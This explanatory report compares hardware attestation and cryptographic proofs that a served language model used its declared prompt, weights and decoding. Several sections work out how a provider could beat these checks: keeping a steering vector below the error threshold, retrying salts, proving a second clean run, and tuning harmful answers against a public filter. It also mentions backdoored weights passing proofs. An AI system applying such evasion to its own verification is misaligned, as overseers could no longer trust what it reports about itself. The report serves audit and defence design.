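Some processors and cloud services can run a program in an isolated area, called an enclave, and sign a statement about which program it was. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use this kind of attestation to show that a safety filter checked an answer. Their test system ran OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on Amazon's cloud service. It works in four steps:

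1. The developer loads a public program containing the filter, and the hardware records the program's fingerprint.
2. The developer then loads its private agent, including the system prompt, which the fingerprint does not cover.
3. For each request, the program runs the agent and applies the filter. The hardware signs a document containing the program's fingerprint and a second fingerprint of the request and the answer.
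4. The user calculates both fingerprints independently and checks the signature against Amazon's published certificate.

The researchers tampered with a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100, and the answer shown to the user in another 100. The user's check caught every change. This confirms that the fingerprints and signatures work as they should, but the researchers did not test an agent that tries to get around the filter from inside the enclave.

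The enclave made filtering and answering 25% to 38% slower. Signing added about a tenth of a second, and checking the signature took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, more than 18 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the same agent. This is still only about $140 a month.

As built, the system would not reveal any of the five runtime adjustments. The developer could rewrite the system prompt between two answers, and both answers would still have valid signatures. The main model, GPT-5.1, ran on external servers behind an API, so the hardware could not attest to its weights, steering vectors or decoding. The content filter's model, Llama Guard 3, also ran elsewhere. The signed code showed which service the program called, but users had to trust that service to run the right model.

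A valid signature also doesn't show that the answer is safe. On the test data, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content. Because the filter is public, a malicious developer can practise against it until harmful answers get through. Jin and colleagues say nobody should advertise their system as "proof-of-safety".

A provider could attest to much more by running the model on secure hardware. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for cryptographic proofs, cites measurements in which protected mode on Nvidia's H100 chips reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% with one. If the signed fingerprint covered the whole configuration, attestation should expose any undeclared change to it. This is an inference from how attestation works, and it fails for any setting that the software loads after the hardware has recorded the fingerprint. Users would also have to trust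 the chip maker's keys and software, and the chip's protection against attacks that extract secrets while it is running.

### Exact proofs for open models

A cryptographic proof lets someone check a long computation without repeating it or seeing all its inputs. The prover turns the computation into a large set of equations and commits to every intermediate value. Random challenges then make a false result extremely unlikely to pass.

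Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2, 2026) presented FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that it produced a given response. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that FlashProve has proved the output of a model with about 400 billion parameters while keeping the weights secret. By default, though, each proof checks only one token, the most likely one after a passage of up to 1,024 tokens, so it would not check guidance that acted on the other words of an answer.

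Sable, Solberg's own system, proves the whole answer. It shows that a committed model, given a particular prompt and random seed, produced exactly the tokens in that answer. Rounding makes ordinary inference too imprecise for such a proof, so Solberg replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and has fixed rules for every rounding step. A provider can prove its answers only if it serves this version.

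Sable checks the answer against three things that the provider does not control:

- The weights, and every other constant in the model, have to match public fingerprints. Anyone who has an open model can calculate these.
- The user must have the full sequence of token numbers. If the provider puts a hidden system prompt in front, its proof covers a different sequence and the user's software rejects it.
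- The user supplies a random number that determines the seed, so the provider can't try many seeds and choose among the answers. It can still refuse to answer, and Solberg suggests that users count refusals.

Sable should therefore expose an undeclared use of any of the five mechanisms. A hidden prompt or conditioning token would change the token sequence. Mixed weights or a steering vector folded into a bias would change the fingerprint. The equations have no step that adds a separate vector or a second model's logits, so an answer produced that way would have no valid proof unless the adjustment left every token unchanged. Solberg did not test these cases.

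For Qwen2.5-32B, proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost about 6.4 cents. Across the lengths tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The proofs for three models were 106 to 477 MiB and took 19 to 56 seconds to check on one processor core. An auditor could reasonably use such proofs, but producing and checking one for every message in a chat would be impractical.

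Switching to whole numbers also changes the model. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B matched the original's most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. An auditor who tested the original would have to repeat the tests on the version the proof covers.

Sable is unsuitable for closed models because each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all the weights. With an open model, a verifier could use replay instead, but Sable's result is exact, and checking it doesn't require the weights or a graphics processor.

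### Proofs that keep the prompt and weights secret

Song, an independent researcher, designed FlashProve-Next for closed services. Its commitment covers the weights, the number formats, the tokenizer, the chat templates, any hidden prompts and the sampling rule, and the proof reveals none of these. Users also cannot forge the markers that show who is speaking, because reserved tokens can enter only through the parts of the template meant for them.

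The provider runs its usual software and saves intermediate values as it answers. Afterwards, it proves a random sample of the calculations. For each sampled block, such as one matrix multiplication, the proof repeats only that step on the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output matches, within an allowance for rounding. The proof also checks a sample of the generated tokens against the sampling rule.

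By default, Song guarantees rejection only if at least 50% of the computation, weighted by cost, is wrong, or at least 50% of the tokens break the sampling rule. Most ways of saving money would reach the 50% threshold, since using a smaller model or compressing all the weights makes nearly every charged calculation wrong.

The system draws 105 samples from the prompt's computation, 105 from the answer's computation and 105 from the choice of tokens. A provider might retry a failed proof many times, so Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts. If half of one group is wrong, the chance that even one attempt will miss every error is at most

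$$2^{64} \times 0.5^{105} = 2^{-41}$$

Lowering the threshold to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and raise the cost about 6.6 times.

The proofs are slow to produce even at 50%. In one test, a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 3.8 seconds to produce a short answer, and the provider's software took about 65 minutes to prove it. A later version with 153 samples, run on a different graphics processor, took about nine and a half minutes, roughly 103 times as long as producing the answer. Checking that proof took 11 seconds on an ordinary processor. Song suggests proving about 1% of answers, chosen after the provider has committed to all of them.

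Song also tested the design against 13 kinds of tampering, including a changed system prompt, altered weights, weights compressed to 4 bits, skipped layers and a changed answer. Using only 12 samples per proof, the verifier rejected all 13 and accepted an honest proof. None of the cases involved a steering vector or a guide model.

Song excludes several kinds of cheating from the guarantee. The provider could alter a minority of the tokens after doing the full computation. It could also try several values of its own random number, which influences the choice of words. For example, it could generate ten complete answers, keep the one most favourable to its product and prove that the committed model wrote it, since every token would obey the sampling rule. This would delay the start of the answer, but an outsider might blame a busy server. Sable prevents this selection by using the customer's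 random number.

### Could a steering vector stay below the threshold?

The rules for counting errors in Song's paper suggest that a steering vector added at one layer would usually stay far below 50%, but this is an inference, because the paper doesn't discuss steering vectors.

If the provider adds a vector to the residual stream after layer 20 of an 80-layer model and records the shifted values, the check on the step that produced those values fails, because the output is wrong by more than rounding allows. But layer 21 takes the shifted values as its recorded input and processes them correctly, and every later layer does the same with its own recorded input. The vector changes all the later activations, but only one step per token is wrong.

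Song's accounting rule counts an error against that one step and the next few attention and feed-forward parts that depend on it, which still amounts to only two or three layers. In a similar manipulation, a provider sets the residual stream of earlier tokens to zero from layer 6 of an 80-layer model onwards. Song estimates that this error would count against about 4% of the computation. The share would probably be about the same for a steering vector at one layer. In a 28-layer model it might be 10%, and steering at three layers would at most triple it.

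A vector below the threshold can still be caught, because a single sampled error makes the proof fail. If 4% of the computation is wrong, the chance that all 210 samples miss it is $0.96^{210}$, or about 1 in 5,300. However, the provider can change a salt to get a new sample and inspect it before starting the compute-intensive part of the proof. A few thousand tries would probably be enough to find a sample that misses every error. Song's guarantee does not cover errors this small.

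The later version has an option that largely solves this. The provider first sends the user or auditor a commitment to the answer and its computation, and only then receives the random number that selects the samples, so it gets only one try. With 102 samples, a vector that affected 4% of the computation would escape detection about 1.6% of the time. Anyone worried about steering should insist on this option and treat a missing proof as a failure.

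A provider could also hide the vector without any wrong calculations. It would write the answer with the steered model, then run the committed model over the finished text and record that second run. The only errors would be the tokens that the committed model would not have chosen. Their share depends on the vector, but it could be as low as the roughly 10% of tokens that *Nudging* affected. At 10%, a provider that could retry would need about 64,000 tries on average to get a sample of 105 tokens with no errors. If an outside random number picked the sample, so that the provider could not retry, a sample of 51 tokens would miss every error about 0.5% of the time.

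The same trick works for a hidden prompt, a conditioning token or a mix of weights, so the 50% threshold for tokens matters more than the threshold for computation. Song's test of a changed system prompt shows that a provider can't substitute another prompt in the proof. The test doesn't rule out a provider generating the answer with another prompt and then proving a second run with the committed one.

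### Which changes each method would expose

The table covers cases where the provider has declared one setting and secretly used another. An asterisk means the method works only if the provider submits evidence from the run that wrote the answer, not from a second run over the finished text. Only two entries, those for system prompts and weights under FlashProve-Next, are based on a direct or close experimental test. The others are inferences from how the methods work.

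| Undeclared change | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR | Proof-of-Guardrail | FlashProve-Next | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | If enough tokens change | Likely* | No | Yes* | Yes |
| Conditioning token | If enough tokens change | Likely* | No | Yes* | Yes |
| Steering vector | If enough tokens change | Likely* | No | Not guaranteed | Yes |
| Weight interpolation | If enough tokens change | Likely* | No | Yes* | Yes |
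| Decoding-time guidance | If enough tokens change | No | No | Only if half the tokens break the rule | Yes |

Sable has the best coverage but is the least suitable for the services most people use, which have closed weights and hidden prompts. For those services, attesting to the whole system on secure hardware currently looks more practical than a cryptographic proof. Attestation slows the service by a few percent, while a cryptographic proof multiplies the computing many times over. If the signed program had to generate the answer itself, a provider also could not cheat by doing a second run over the finished text. The weakness of attestation is that it requires trust in the hardware.

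### When the committed setting is a bad one

A provider could commit to a system prompt that favours one political party, and every slanted answer would come with a valid proof. It could also build a steering vector into the committed model as a bias term. FlashProve-Next keeps the prompt and the model's structure secret, so the public would see neither the slanted prompt nor the vector. Song likewise excludes hidden triggers trained into the weights, since a model with a backdoor still computes its answers correctly.

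Someone therefore has to see the committed configuration and test what it does. For a system prompt, the provider could show an auditor the text and the salt, and the auditor could recalculate the fingerprint. In Song's design, one fingerprint covers both the prompt and the secret key behind the random choices, so this check would also reveal the key, and the provider would need to replace it afterwards.

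FlashProve-Next makes each new commitment public, so outsiders can at least see that something has changed, though they can't tell whether it was the weights or the prompt. Under a system like this, whoever edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 would have had to publish a new commitment or leave Grok's answers without valid proofs. But if xAI's software had automatically published a commitment to whatever prompt it loaded, Grok's remarks about "white genocide" would all have come with valid proofs.
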